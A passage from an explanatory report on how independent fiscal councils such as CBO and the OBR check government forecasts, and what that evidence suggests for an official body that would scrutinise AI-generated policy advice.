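The ministry would do better to choose a checker that works differently from its own model, even one that is somewhat less accurate. Suppose the errors of the ministry's model have a standard deviation of 10. If a second model is just as accurate but the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 9.5. If the second estimate comes instead from an economist using a traditional pension model, with a standard deviation of 12 and a correlation of 0.2,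 that figure falls to about 8.5. To make such choices, the ministry would have to measure correlations on questions with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to do this by comparing how often two models give the same wrong answer with how often other models do on the same question. This helps to distinguish similarity between the two models from errors that most models make on that question.

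Several similar models can still help find doubtful answers. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions. A checker who investigated every disagreement would therefore have had a chance to catch almost every mistake, while one who counted votes would have missed many. But checking every disagreement would take a lot of work, and policy questions don't come with an answer key. This is a reason to use rival models to contest advice rather than to certify it.

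### Manski's case for ranges

The economist Charles Manski objects to giving a single number at all. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he argues that policy analysts routinely express more certainty than their assumptions can support. One of his main examples is CBO's estimate, given without a range, that the 2010 health reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The law would change how employers, insurers and patients behaved, and nobody could predict those changes so precisely. Manski calls such a figure a conventional certitude, one that people agree to treat as certain although few of them believe it.

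Rival scorekeepers don't solve this problem if each publishes its own single number. Manski calls this "dueling certitudes". Each group reaches a firm conclusion from strong assumptions, and readers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the assumptions. He wants CBO to publish a low and a high score, based on assumptions a reasonable person could accept. If Congress needs one number for its budget rules, it can adopt a convention for choosing a point inside the range.

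A common objection is that politicians won't use ranges. Manski himself retells a story in which President Johnson dismisses an economist's range by saying that ranges are for cattle. The objection has some merit, because a range wide enough to reflect the actual uncertainty may be too wide to help anyone decide.

For the 2025 act, however, legislators would have learned more from a range than from CBO's number alone. Across the five groups in the table, the conventional cost without interest runs from $3.1 trillion to $4.1 trillion, and the effect on GDP runs from −0.3 to +0.7 percent. All five groups estimate that the law adds trillions to deficits, but they disagree on whether it would make the economy larger or smaller.

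Five groups that share a baseline could all be wrong in the same direction, so the truth may well lie outside their estimates. The spread between rivals is therefore not quite the range Manski wants. Somebody also has to decide whose estimates count. Including the White House council would raise the top of the GDP range from 0.7 to 2.7 percent. The council's omission of particular costs, which McBride identified, is a good reason to leave it out, but its distance from the other estimates would not be enough by itself.

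An AI system could produce a range like Manski's fairly easily by rerunning an analysis under many combinations of assumptions, but the ministry would still have to justify which assumptions it allowed.

### The case for one number

Rival estimates also give politicians more to choose from. Fox Business describes both parties picking the projections that suit them, and reports that the White House press secretary called CBO partisan and pointed to the president's economists instead. The White House's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026) criticizes CBO's forecasting record. CBO forecast in 2018 that the 2017 tax cuts would reduce revenue, but revenue in 2024 reached the level CBO had expected without the cuts. The White House credits the tax cuts, although those years also included a pandemic and heavy relief spending.

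None of the independent groups found that the 2025 act would reduce deficits, so politicians who wanted to claim that it would had to use the administration's figures. They could have done so even if CBO had been the only other scorekeeper, so having several scorekeepers was not really to blame. The outside estimates probably made CBO's estimate more difficult to dismiss, because it is hard to accuse CBO of bias against tax cuts when the Tax Foundation's total is almost the same.

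The argument for using a single score is much stronger when the score has legal force. Suppose four groups' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 billion. If a bill's sponsor could choose which score counted, the lowest of the four would understate the cost by about $10 billion on average. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, the average understatement would be about $6.5 billion. Independent errors make the average of the four scores more accurate, but they also let a dishonest sponsor understate the cost by more.

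Congress sensibly enforces its budget rules with one set of official estimates and leaves outside groups free to criticise them. That arrangement failed to protect the rules in 2025, when the Senate's budget chairman chose the baseline, which had the same effect as choosing the scorekeeper.

AI makes it very easy to shop for an estimate. An official could ask twenty models in an afternoon, and under the same assumptions the lowest of twenty independent estimates would be almost $19 billion too low. A government that wants several AI opinions should therefore name the models and fix the question before running any of them, and publish every answer.

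### Borrowed information

Another weakness of outside forecasters is that they often depend on the government they are supposed to check. *Fiscal Forecast Errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2012) compared governments' own deficit forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 with those of the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes economic analysis. Merola and Pérez found that the international bodies' forecasts were neither more accurate than the governments' nor free of political bias.

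They explain this with a simple model. A government knows things that outsiders don't, such as how fast its departments are spending, but it may also shade its forecast for political reasons. An outsider can ignore the government's forecast and do without the private information, or it can stay close to the forecast and absorb some of the bias. In the second case, its error has three parts:

error = missing information + inherited political bias + ordinary forecasting error

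The outsider can reduce the first part only by accepting some of the second, because it sees only the government's final number and can't separate the knowledge in it from the spin.

The data fit this account fairly well. Late in the year, when inside information about spending matters most, governments forecast their deficits for that year more accurately than the international bodies did. In election years, the forecasts as a whole understated deficits by about 0.44 percent of GDP. The bias was largest in the governments' forecasts, but the Commission and the OECD shared it.

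Copying may not be the only explanation. If a government secretly spends more before an election, an outside forecaster who copied nothing will also underestimate the deficit. But election dates are usually known in advance, so a forecaster who had noticed the pattern could have allowed for it.

The journal version, *Fiscal forecast errors* (2013), suggests that independent national institutions might do better, because they may have better access to inside information than international bodies. The OBR, for example, has a right to data from the tax authority. A forecaster with the underlying records doesn't have to guess what the government knows from the number it publishes.

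Rival AI systems would face the same difficulty. If a ministry gives a second model its own briefing paper and asks whether the conclusion is sound, the second model starts from the facts the ministry chose to include. The checker should give the rival model the raw data and get an estimate before showing it the ministry's answer. Even then, she would need some data the ministry hadn't selected.

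## Whether independent checks change policy

Scoring, reviewing, auditing and rival estimating are worth paying for only if they change what governments do. Economists have studied whether they do mainly by looking at fiscal councils, which are independent bodies, such as CBO and the OBR, that assess budget plans. Most councils can't change a tax rate or stop a spending programme, so they can affect policy only through the people who read their reports.

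### How a body without power could matter

In *Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma and Debrun (2016) model how this might work. A voter who sees a tax cut and a new hospital can't tell whether ministers managed public money well, benefited from an economic boom, or borrowed the money. Since borrowing helps a government look competent, governments in the model borrow too much.

A fiscal council tells voters more about how the government paid for a project such as a hospital. According to a VoxEU summary of one model, this has two benefits: voters elect competent governments more often, and whichever government is in office borrows less because borrowing does less to improve its image. The second benefit doesn't depend on anyone losing an election, because ministers who expect voters to see through a giveaway have less reason to offer one.

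A simplified calculation shows how much a report could change a minister's incentives. Suppose the voter has two clues about the government's competence, the services she sees and the council's report, and each clue is the truth plus a random error. Ignoring what she believed beforehand, her best estimate gives the services a weight of:

(1/Vs) / (1/Vs + 1/Vr)

Vs is the error variance of the services clue and Vr is that of the report. Without a report, she has to give the services a weight of 1. If the report is as reliable as the services clue, the weight falls to one half. If Vr is a quarter of Vs, the weight falls to one fifth, and a minister who borrows to provide more services gains only a fifth as much reputation as without a report.

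The argument assumes that journalists or opposition politicians will pass on a council's findings without distorting them, since few people read fiscal reports. It also assumes that voters will believe the council is impartial and care enough about competence to change their vote. Beetsma and Debrun scored existing councils on whether their design suits the job of informing voters, looking at their mandate, their ability to publish, their access to the budget process and their independence. Almost two-thirds seemed relatively well designed, but the press and voters may still ignore a well-designed council.

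Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof (2017), in *The Political Economy of Fiscal Transparency and Independent Fiscal Councils*, drop the assumption that voters care only about competence. In their model, voters may also prefer one party's spending plans, such as a railway rather than a motorway, however well either party manages money. A council can then increase borrowing. A party that expects to lose the next election has a reason to borrow and spend now, because its successor will have to repay the debt. A council that might expose a very popular government as incompetent lowers its chances of re-election, so the government borrows more. The model shows a similar danger for very unpopular governments.

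The paper has no data showing a council having this effect, so its argument is only a warning about the mechanism. The model also implies that popular governments may not want a council, which makes evidence from countries that have one harder to interpret.

### Smaller forecasting errors

If councils make it harder to mislead voters, governments' forecasts should improve. In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) tested this on 27 EU countries, using the forecasts that governments publish under EU budget rules. To calculate the forecast error for each year, they took the government's forecast from the year before and subtracted the estimate made the year after. A positive error means the government was too optimistic.

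They measured both the average bias in the errors and their typical size. A ministry that is two points too optimistic one year and two points too pessimistic the next has no average bias, but its typical error is still two points. They then estimated how each measure changed within a country when it had a council, allowing for events that affected every country in the same year, the strength of the country's fiscal rules, its debt and the state of its economy. They did the same for how well countries kept to their own limits on deficits and spending.

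| What the researchers measured | Estimated change with a council (percentage points) | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism of growth forecasts | −0.34 | 0.29 | No |
| Size of errors in growth forecasts | +0.25 | 0.43 | No |
| Optimism of primary balance forecasts | −0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Size of errors in primary balance forecasts | −1.13 | 0.60 | At the 10 percent level |
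| Margin within deficit and spending limits | +1.06 | 0.55 | At the 10 percent level |

The primary balance excludes interest, and the last three rows are in percent of GDP. The fourth row shows the most encouraging result on forecasts, an improvement of 1.13 points, or about two-thirds of the average error in the sample. But the standard error is so large that the true effect could plausibly be twice as big or close to zero. The estimate also depends on what else the researchers control for. It rises to 1.26 points, and is significant at the stricter 5 percent level, when they control for short-term interest rates. It falls to 0.73 when they control for long-term rates, which they could do for only 19 countries.

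Simple averages of the growth results can mislead. Growth forecasts missed by about half a point less in the years when countries had a council. Once the researchers allowed for differences between countries and years, that advantage disappeared, and the estimated errors were larger with a council. Many of the councils opened after 2008, so the years without one probably include more of the financial crisis, when nearly every forecast was badly wrong.

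Tighter fiscal rules, by contrast, were associated with more optimistic budget forecasts. A government that must keep its projected deficit below a limit can cut spending or assume higher tax receipts. An outside check is most useful where governments are tempted to assume higher receipts, although Beetsma and colleagues found some signs that councils had less influence over growth forecasts in countries with stronger rules.

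The more recent *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) found more encouraging results, using budget projections from 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019. Because countries set up their councils at different times, the study could compare changes in forecast errors where a council had just started with changes elsewhere over the same years. Errors in growth forecasts shrank within two years of a council starting, while errors in government revenue and spending forecasts took four to five years to shrink.

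Metz and colleagues think the delay fits a story about reputation, in which governments change their habits only after several years of public criticism. A slower improvement in the finance ministry's staff or statistics that happened to begin at the same time would fit too. The delay may help explain why the 2018 study found so little. About half of the councils set up after 2007 opened after 2013, so researchers using data up to the mid-2010s could follow them for only a few years. The delay can't explain the disagreement over growth forecasts, because those supposedly improve fastest.

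Together, the two studies make it more likely than not that councils improve budget forecasts. Better forecasts don't necessarily mean better policy, because a government can accurately predict a reckless deficit. Where the council writes the official forecast itself, as the OBR does, forecasts may improve simply because the government no longer produces them.

### Deficits and broken rules

The last row of the table is closer to what governments do, because it compares a country's actual deficit or spending with the limit the country had set itself. With a council, countries did better against their limits by about 1 percent of GDP. An effect of this size would matter a great deal, since countries in the data missed their deficit limits by an average of 0.94 percent of GDP.

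The link seems to depend partly on forecasts. Governments that made more optimistic forecasts were more likely to break their limits later, and the effect of having a council was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for budget forecast errors. Councils may plausibly make it harder for governments to start the year with a budget that relies on unrealistic forecasts. But the loss of significance is weak evidence for this explanation, especially in a sample of about 200 observations. The result also becomes less certain when the researchers add political variables, such as how often the government changes.

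They found no improvement for limits on total debt. This is not very surprising, since debt builds up over decades and a bank rescue or a recession can add to it whatever the finance minister does. The best evidence therefore concerns annual budgets, even though people usually want a council to control long-run debt.

A government can also meet a limit by moving spending off the books, and the study couldn't detect this. Beetsma and colleagues worry that councils might even encourage it by making honest overspending more embarrassing. The same thing could happen with AI policy advice if a ministry moved its doubtful analysis into documents the checker had no right to see.

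The wider evidence since then is discouraging. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counted 54 councils at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010. Over the two decades to 2024, countries with fiscal rules exceeded their deficit limits 47 percent of the time and debt limits 44 percent of the time. Five years after the start of the pandemic, about 40 percent of advanced economies and 60 percent of other countries were still above their deficit limits, typically by 2 to 2.5 percent of GDP.

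The count of broken limits doesn't show whether councils work, because fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules have one, many governments legally suspended their rules during the pandemic, and deficits might have been larger without councils. In a staff note based on the same databases, Martinez, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) conclude that councils reinforce compliance, but the count shows that creating one is not enough to make governments keep their promises.

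Councils often have few powers once they have delivered an opinion. Some have a comply-or-explain arrangement, under which the government must either follow the council's assessment or publicly explain why it doesn't, which a minister can usually do. Alonso and colleagues list Britain, Spain and Grenada among the countries where the council's role in the budget process may be limited to this arrangement or to consultation.

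### Who sets up a council, and why

The most obvious worry is that careful governments are more likely to create councils. The 2018 study compares each country with itself, which removes any lasting difference between countries, such as the possibility that Danes have always been more careful with public money than Greeks. But this comparison doesn't account for a change in attitude within a country. A finance minister who has just decided to stop manipulating the forecasts might set up a council to prove it, and the forecasts would have improved anyway. To help separate the effect of the council from that of the change in attitude, the researchers looked for an outside factor that influenced the creation of councils but not the quality of forecasts, and couldn't find one.

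EU law only partly solves this problem. A 2011 directive and further rules in 2013 required member states to have independent bodies monitor their fiscal rules, so governments that would never have chosen a watchdog got one. Of the 27 councils set up between 2007 and 2016, 20 are in Europe. But the EU imposed this requirement during a debt crisis, when it was also tightening its rules and bond buyers were watching governments closely. Researchers can't easily allow for a crisis that hit Greece much harder than Sweden, as they could for something that affected every country equally.

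Councils that governments didn't ask for may also be weaker. Many have better legal safeguards than the older ones, but some lack money and staff, and they may have little domestic support. If they are weaker, an average over all councils would understate what a good one can do.

That average also covers very different institutions. The Netherlands has a planning bureau whose forecasts the government must use when it prepares the budget, and a second body that neither prepares nor assesses forecasts. A study that records only whether a country has a council treats a well-staffed forecasting office and a small committee as the same. Beetsma and colleagues tried to find out which features mattered, including legal independence and protected budgets, but the differences were too small or too uncertain to detect. Designers of a new body therefore have very little statistical evidence about which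 features to copy.

Fiscal rules also make it hard to isolate a council's effect. According to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, most countries with a council had fiscal rules first, and only 11 had the council first. This helps a little, because researchers can see how a country behaved under its rules before it had a council. But countries with stronger councils also tend to have stronger rules. Alonso and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between their scores for the two, so either one may explain why a country does well.

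### Britain in September 2022

Statistical studies can't show what happens when a government does without its checker. In the best-known example, Kwasi Kwarteng, the chancellor in Liz Truss's new British government, announced tax cuts on September 23, 2022, worth about £45 billion a year, the largest package in half a century. He published no OBR forecast alongside them, although the OBR had sent him a draft on his first day in office and offered to update it to include his plans. The law required two OBR forecasts a year, but not one for every large announcement, and the government avoided calling this announcement a budget.

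The pound fell to a record low against the dollar the following Monday. Interest rates on long-term government bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days, and on September 28 the Bank of England began buying bonds to stop pension funds from having to sell theirs in a panic. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on October 14. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed almost all the tax cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation that week.

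Supporters of independent checks can reasonably say that the missing forecast made things worse. Investors had to guess how much the government would borrow, and they knew ministers had turned down the offer of a forecast. Refusing a check is also informative, since a chancellor with a flattering forecast would probably have published it. Hunt's first full budget statement that November came with an OBR forecast.

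The episode can't show how much the missing forecast mattered, though. The tax cuts were large and the government hadn't said how it would pay for them, so an OBR report confirming this might have alarmed investors just as much. Interest rates were rising around the world. The Bank of England had confirmed plans to sell government bonds the day before the announcement, and pension funds had made themselves vulnerable by borrowing to invest. Ministers had also just sacked the Treasury's most senior official. In March 2020, the government had promised to pay the wages of millions of furloughed workers, at enormous cost, without an OBR forecast for the scheme, and there was no comparable loss of confidence. Investors evidently don't punish every missing forecast, and they seem to have objected to this one because they already doubted the policy.

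The case also counts against councils in one respect. By 2022 the OBR had existed for 12 years and had a good reputation, but it did not deter the government from announcing the package. Bond buyers forced the reversal without having an OBR report on the package. However, a council's successes are hard to see. If a chancellor privately drops a bad idea because the OBR would embarrass her, there may be no public record that she ever had it.

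The Labour government elected in 2024 responded with the Budget Responsibility Act, which it called a "fiscal lock". Before ministers announce permanent measures that would cost at least 1 percent of GDP in a single year, the Treasury must ask the OBR to assess them. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must produce an assessment anyway. The Act exempts temporary responses to an emergency, which would include something like the 2020 wage scheme.

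The lock would have applied to Kwarteng's package. Under it, a chancellor can no longer prevent an OBR report by not asking for one. The OBR still can't block a policy, and a government with a majority could go ahead after a terrible report or repeal the law. The threshold is also high, at one percent of GDP, or roughly £30 billion, so a very expensive mistake could still fall below it.

### Does AI advice resemble a budget forecast?

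Beetsma and colleagues suggest a reason why councils might improve budget forecasts more than growth forecasts. Banks, universities and international organisations all forecast growth, so an unusually optimistic forecast from a finance ministry stands out. Far fewer outsiders forecast the public finances, and they lack information that the ministry has, so the ministry has something close to a monopoly on budget forecasts until a council is set up.

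If this explanation is right, we know where a body that checks AI policy advice would be most useful. But the researchers proposed it after seeing their results and didn't test it separately. It also fits badly with the results from Metz and colleagues, in which growth forecasts improved too, and sooner, even though governments already faced plenty of competition in forecasting growth. Perhaps growth forecasts are easier to correct, since a ministry can move them towards the consensus in an afternoon, while better revenue forecasts require new models.

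AI has weakened the monopoly in one way. When a ministry asks an AI system whether higher tuition fees would discourage poorer students, the system may be using published research that anyone can read. A newspaper or an opposition party can put the same question to a commercial model and get a rival answer the same day. Advice of this kind is more like a growth forecast than a budget forecast, and an official checker might add little beyond a more careful reading of the research.

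If an AI system works from confidential tax returns or benefit records, outsiders would have to check its advice without that data or start from the ministry's published figures. They would then risk inheriting the ministry's bias, as Merola and Pérez found that international forecasters did. A checker with a legal right to the records could examine the AI's advice as a fiscal council examines the budget.

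Even when all the data are public, the ministry has a monopoly on the instructions and discarded drafts behind its answer, and a rival model can't recover them. If the monopoly argument holds at all, a checker may benefit more from a right to see these records than from a better model of its own.

AI policy advice takes longer to check than a budget forecast. A government forecasts its deficit every year and publishes the result soon afterwards, so a council can build up a record of misses that voters and journalists understand. Even with annual results, revenue and spending forecasts took four or five years to improve, according to figures from Metz and colleagues. A recommendation to restructure the school system has no comparable annual figure to check it against. A ministry may also replace its AI system several times in five years, so the checker would have to keep a record on the ministry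 as well as on each model, because the ministry chooses the systems and acts on their advice.

Investors also have money at stake in budgets. They could refuse to lend to Truss's government at the old interest rate, and they reacted within hours. If a government ignored a critical report on an AI-designed scheme for allocating social housing, no market would force it to reconsider. The families who lost out might never learn that the report existed. Pressure would have to come from voters, courts or members of parliament, who all act more slowly.

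A new body would therefore be most likely to change policy if it started with AI forecasts that departments repeat every year from private data, such as how many people will claim a benefit. The fiscal evidence is most relevant to these forecasts, and a ministry that kept getting them wrong would eventually have to explain why. For a single large recommendation, the fiscal lock is a better model because it requires an independent report before the announcement, when ministers can still change their minds without admitting it publicly.

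## Keeping a checker independent

The more a checker's reports affect policy, the more a government gains by weakening the checker. A minister can leave the checker's top job empty, trim its budget or send it data late, and it will still look independent on paper. She rarely has to close the office or dictate its findings.

### Five protections

Independence is easier to judge as five separate protections, because a body that lacks only one of them can still lose its influence. The table shows how many of the EU's 31 independent fiscal institutions have each protection, according to the European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025).

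| Protection | What it guards against | How common it is in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | A minister choosing a friendly head or sacking a critical one | Most have appointment procedures set in law, but finance ministries often have a strong influence on nominations |
| Budget | Cuts after an unwelcome report | Very few countries protect it by law |
| Freedom to publish | Suppressed findings | Every member state except France, whose council can give opinions only on a fixed list of budget laws |
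| Access to information | Missing or late data | About three-quarters have a legal right, and some others have formal agreements |
| Freedom from instruction | Orders about what to conclude | About half have an explicit ban, and another third have a general legal statement of independence |

Funding is the least protected part of a checker's independence. Malta ties its council's funding to inflation, Latvia requires enough money for certain tasks, and Portugal allows cuts only in exceptional circumstances. Almost everywhere else, a government with a majority can cut funding through the ordinary budget process. The median institution had about €900,000 in 2024, so a finance minister could seriously weaken such a body with a cut too small for most people to notice.

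Some institutions with a legal right to information still get it late or incomplete, often when it concerns measures in a coming budget, and a few have signed agreements with ministries that fix its content, format and timing. Chote offered a possible reason in evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, printed in the committee's *The OBR* (2026). Councils that judge a government's forecast tend to have more trouble getting information than councils that write the official forecast. A chancellor who needs the OBR's forecast for her budget has to supply the data, but a ministry that has finished its own forecast gains nothing by helping someone criticise it. A body that checked AI policy advice would usually be dealing with ministries that had just as little to gain from helping.

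Custom can also take the place of law, as in Denmark and the Netherlands, where governments respond to their long-established institutions without any legal duty to do so. The counts in the table are therefore only a rough guide, especially since they rest largely on what the institutions reported about themselves.

### The OBR without a chair

On November 26, 2025, people outside government opened the OBR's new forecast on its website before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, delivered the accompanying budget. The OBR investigated, called this the worst failure in its history, and held its leadership over the years responsible, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025). Richard Hughes, who had succeeded Chote as chair, resigned on December 1.

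The OBR had apparently kept a separate website to show its independence from the Treasury, as an MP noted in Westminster Brief's *OBR*. It had to publish its next forecast, in March 2026, through the Treasury because its own new arrangements weren't ready. Nobody has suggested that the Treasury interfered. But a small body may run its own systems badly, and if it uses the government's instead, it depends on the government to publish its criticism.

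Filling the vacancy took far longer than fixing the website. The Treasury had told Parliament that recruitment would begin within weeks (Sledge, 2026, *Rachel Reeves delays key decision as independence of OBR called into question*), but it didn't advertise the job until February 20. In the Treasury Committee's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel CBE* (2026), the successful candidate said that applications closed at the end of March, he was interviewed on May 8, and he received the offer on June 19. Meanwhile, the OBR's two remaining senior members produced a forecast without a chair for the first time.

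Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, then needed the Treasury Committee's approval. By law the committee must consent to the appointment or dismissal of any of the OBR's three senior members. George Osborne, the chancellor who created the OBR, gave the committee this veto so that nobody could doubt the OBR's independence, according to the committee's September 2026 report. The committee questioned Haskel on July 15 and approved him the next day, seven and a half months after Hughes resigned.

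The Treasury Committee still complained about the timetable, which gave it three weeks between the nomination and the hearing. Its *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026) says the Treasury can't take "a leisurely approach" and then expect MPs to hurry. The committee had previously asked for nominations at least four and a half months before a chair leaves, so that the chancellor could find someone else if the committee rejected the nominee. No chancellor could have met that standard after a sudden resignation, but the Treasury could certainly have moved faster.

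A veto lets MPs block a bad candidate but not choose a good one. It also gets weaker as the next forecast approaches. If the committee had rejected Haskel in July, the OBR would probably have had to prepare the autumn forecast without a chair as well, and MPs would have taken some of the blame. A chancellor could exploit this by nominating late. There is no evidence that Reeves did so on purpose, and Haskel himself attributed part of the delay to the difficulty of getting busy people onto an interview panel.

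Her choice of Haskel also suggests that she was not seeking a compliant chair. He had told Parliament that the government's own Employment Rights Bill would reduce growth. At his hearing he broadly stood by that view, although he wanted to see the detailed rules before estimating the size of the effect. He also said that nobody had asked him about the bill during the selection. Gemma Tetlow of the Institute for Government had warned that a compliant chair would damage confidence in Britain's public finances. She noted that the Treasury, unusually, had treated the OBR's forecasting as fair game in its media briefings before the budget (Tetlow, in *A strong OBR is in everyone's interests*).

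The OBR seems reasonably well funded. A Treasury minister told MPs in December 2025 that its budget had risen by 45 percent since 2021–22. But the Treasury still sets that budget, and Resolution Foundation's *The OBR 15 years on* (2026) recommends separating it from the Treasury's own. Haskel recalled a warning from the OBR's last external reviewer, Laura van Geest, that a government could undermine an independent body by denying it resources. He said that if this happened, he would first talk to the Treasury and then, as the "nuclear option", complain to the committee.

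John Healey, who replaced Reeves as chancellor, presented his first budget on October 28, 2026. A week later the OBR told MPs that much of it was not detailed enough to assess accurately, according to Brusnahan (2026), in *OBR*. The OBR has a legal right to all the government information it reasonably needs, but this right doesn't help when ministers announce a policy before deciding how it will work.

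### Closed, emptied or threatened

The OBR kept its powers after its bad year, but the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, closed after a change of majority. Although OTA's board had six members of Congress from each party, the Republicans who won both chambers in 1994 had promised to shrink government, and they withdrew its funding. It closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that set it up, so OTA still exists in law but has no money or staff.

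OTA's critics said its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some conservatives still resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence plans. It is hard to say which reason mattered most. OTA worked for Congress, so Congress was giving up its own adviser rather than acting as a government silencing its critic. A legislature that set up a body to check AI advice could easily close it in the same way, simply because a new majority didn't value its work.

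Hungary's case is closer to punishment. The country's first Fiscal Council began work in 2009 with its own analysts and members on nine-year terms. In late 2010 it criticised the new government's budget plans, and the government responded by removing nearly all its funding and disbanding its staff. A new council replaced it, made up of the head of the state audit office, the central bank governor and a chair chosen by the president.

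Legal powers are worth very little if the government can replace the people who use them. Under the Hungarian constitution that took effect in 2012, parliament can't pass a budget without the new fiscal council's consent. Chote told the Treasury Committee that only one of the world's roughly 55 fiscal councils can stall a budget in this way. By this measure, Hungary had the most powerful fiscal council in the world soon after it dismantled an independent one.

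GAO, the US public auditor, faced a similar threat in 2025. It decided several times that year that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money Congress had approved. That summer, the House Appropriations Committee backed a bill to cut GAO's budget by almost half. Congress rejected the cut and in November passed a law that kept the budget at about $812 million. The White House has accused CBO of partisanship but doesn't choose its director.

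GAO's head serves a single 15-year term and only Congress can remove him, which protects him well until the term ends. The president then nominates a successor. Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025. The previous vacancy, during which Dodaro was acting head, lasted from 2008 to 2010, much longer than the Treasury's delay over the OBR.

These cases suggest that a checker can stay independent when politicians would lose something by dropping it. Tetlow argues that a weaker OBR would raise Britain's borrowing costs. The Resolution Foundation applies estimates from academic studies to Britain's debt and puts the annual saving from having such a body at £37 billion to £55 billion. That figure is hard to believe, since it implies the OBR lowers the interest rate on the whole national debt by more than one percentage point. But even a small fraction of the saving would give a chancellor a reason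 to leave the OBR alone. A body that checked AI advice on school reform would need stronger legal protection to be equally safe.

### When the checker has too much influence

Some critics think the OBR is too independent. Julian Jessop, an economist at the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, would abolish it and return forecasting to the Treasury. He compares it to football's video referees because he thinks both are fussy and constantly second-guess the people who are supposed to be in charge.

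A more specific complaint is that the OBR counts a policy's effect on growth only if the policy would change the size of the economy by at least 0.1 percent within five years. Bobby Dean, a Liberal Democrat MP on the Treasury Committee, worried that this pushes ministers away from slow or uncertain investments and towards spending cuts, which are easier to score. Haskel called these criticisms fair but said that a government with a good long-term scheme should go ahead anyway. Earlier in the hearing he had said that the threshold is low, about one-seventieth of the growth that the OBR expects over five years. Even a low threshold would exclude ten useful reforms that each add 0.05 percent if they were assessed separately, although Haskel did agree to assess the employment measures together.

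The timing of a forecast can also favour one party. For years the OBR assumed that productivity would recover, and Tetlow says this optimism made it easier for Jeremy Hunt, a Conservative chancellor, to cut payroll taxes before the 2024 election. The OBR lowered its forecast in November 2025, and a Labour chancellor had to deal with the consequences. Tetlow doesn't suggest that the OBR was biased, but she rightly finds Labour's annoyance understandable. Unelected forecasters have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to change an important assumption.

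The OBR's defenders answer that ministers are still free to ignore it. Chote noted that 42 of the 55 councils recommend policies and the OBR doesn't. Haskel said he would be "completely fine" with the Treasury publishing its own estimates to contest the OBR's. Healey told MPs in October that Britain had beaten the forecasts and could do so again. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, blames chancellors in the committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* for leaving themselves such small margins against their own fiscal rules that any change in the forecast matters.

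This is mostly right, but it makes ignoring the OBR sound easier than it is. A chancellor who rejects its forecast may alarm investors, as Kwarteng found when he went without one. Influence of this kind calls for some accountability, and the OBR has a fair amount:

- It must publish an evaluation of its past forecasts every year.
- Its non-executive members must report annually on whether it has acted impartially and with complete discretion. The OBR nominates them and the chancellor appoints them, as ABC Money's *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board* (2026) explains.
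- An outside reviewer must examine its work at least once every five years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2025).
- Its leaders answer questions from MPs in public.

None of this scrutiny lets a minister change a number. Few other European institutions face as much. About two-thirds had never had an external evaluation when the Commission counted, though EU law now requires one.

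Hughes's resignation shows that OBR leaders can lose their jobs over a mistake. The Treasury doesn't always treat its own lapses so strictly. The press published accurate details of a bank tax decision before Healey's budget speech. When the Treasury opened an inquiry, Hillier complained that such inquiries never find anyone at fault (LBC's *MP blasts ‘dead-end’ inquiries as Treasury to probe potential Budget leak*).

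### Depending on the developer

The protections described so far are meant to limit politicians' influence. A body that checked AI policy advice could also depend on the company whose system wrote the advice. It might need the company's permission to rerun the exact version of the model that the ministry used. It would need computing power and testing tools, perhaps from the same company, and its analysts might use the same model to look for mistakes. Haskel told MPs that scientists had become more productive by using Claude and ChatGPT and that the OBR should consider doing something similar, so a scrutiny body could easily become a customer of the company it has to criticise.

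The OBR already depends on others for much of its work. When Chote chaired the OBR, the equivalent of about 125 full-time staff in the tax authority, the benefits department and elsewhere supplied material for its forecasts, and the OBR made the final judgments. Some witnesses have told the Treasury Committee that the OBR relies too much on these outside staff. Haskel thinks it has little choice, since the alternative is to duplicate whole departments. But the tax authority is legally required to cooperate, and it doesn't lose a sale when the OBR rejects one of its estimates.

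An AI developer that could lose a government contract over a critical report could make such a report less likely without doing anything improper. It could be slow to approve access, or retire a version of the model while the checker was still testing it. Companies do both for ordinary commercial reasons, so the checker might never know whether anyone had meant to obstruct her. The Treasury has to give the OBR ten weeks' notice of a budget. If an AI checker had the same ten weeks, a two-week wait for access would use up a fifth of them.

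A checker with enough secure funding can change its supplier of computing power, because several companies rent it out. Money is less useful for getting access to a particular commercial model, because usually only the model's developer can grant access or decide who else may grant it. Free access would be worse than paid access, since the developer could withdraw it without breaking a contract.

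Careful appointments protect against a different risk. The Treasury Committee asked Haskel whether he had ever belonged to a political party and whether anyone had tried to change his written answers. MPs could ask the head of an AI checking body about shares in AI companies and past jobs with them. That would deal with the director's conflicts of interest, but even an entirely honest director would still need access to the developer's model.

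Existing rights to information are probably too narrow for checking AI advice. The OBR has a right to government information and can demand explanations from anyone who holds it. Government information might well include a ministry's instructions to an AI system and the system's answers, even if they are stored on a company's servers. It almost certainly would not include the company's training data or internal test results, unless the company had given them to the government.

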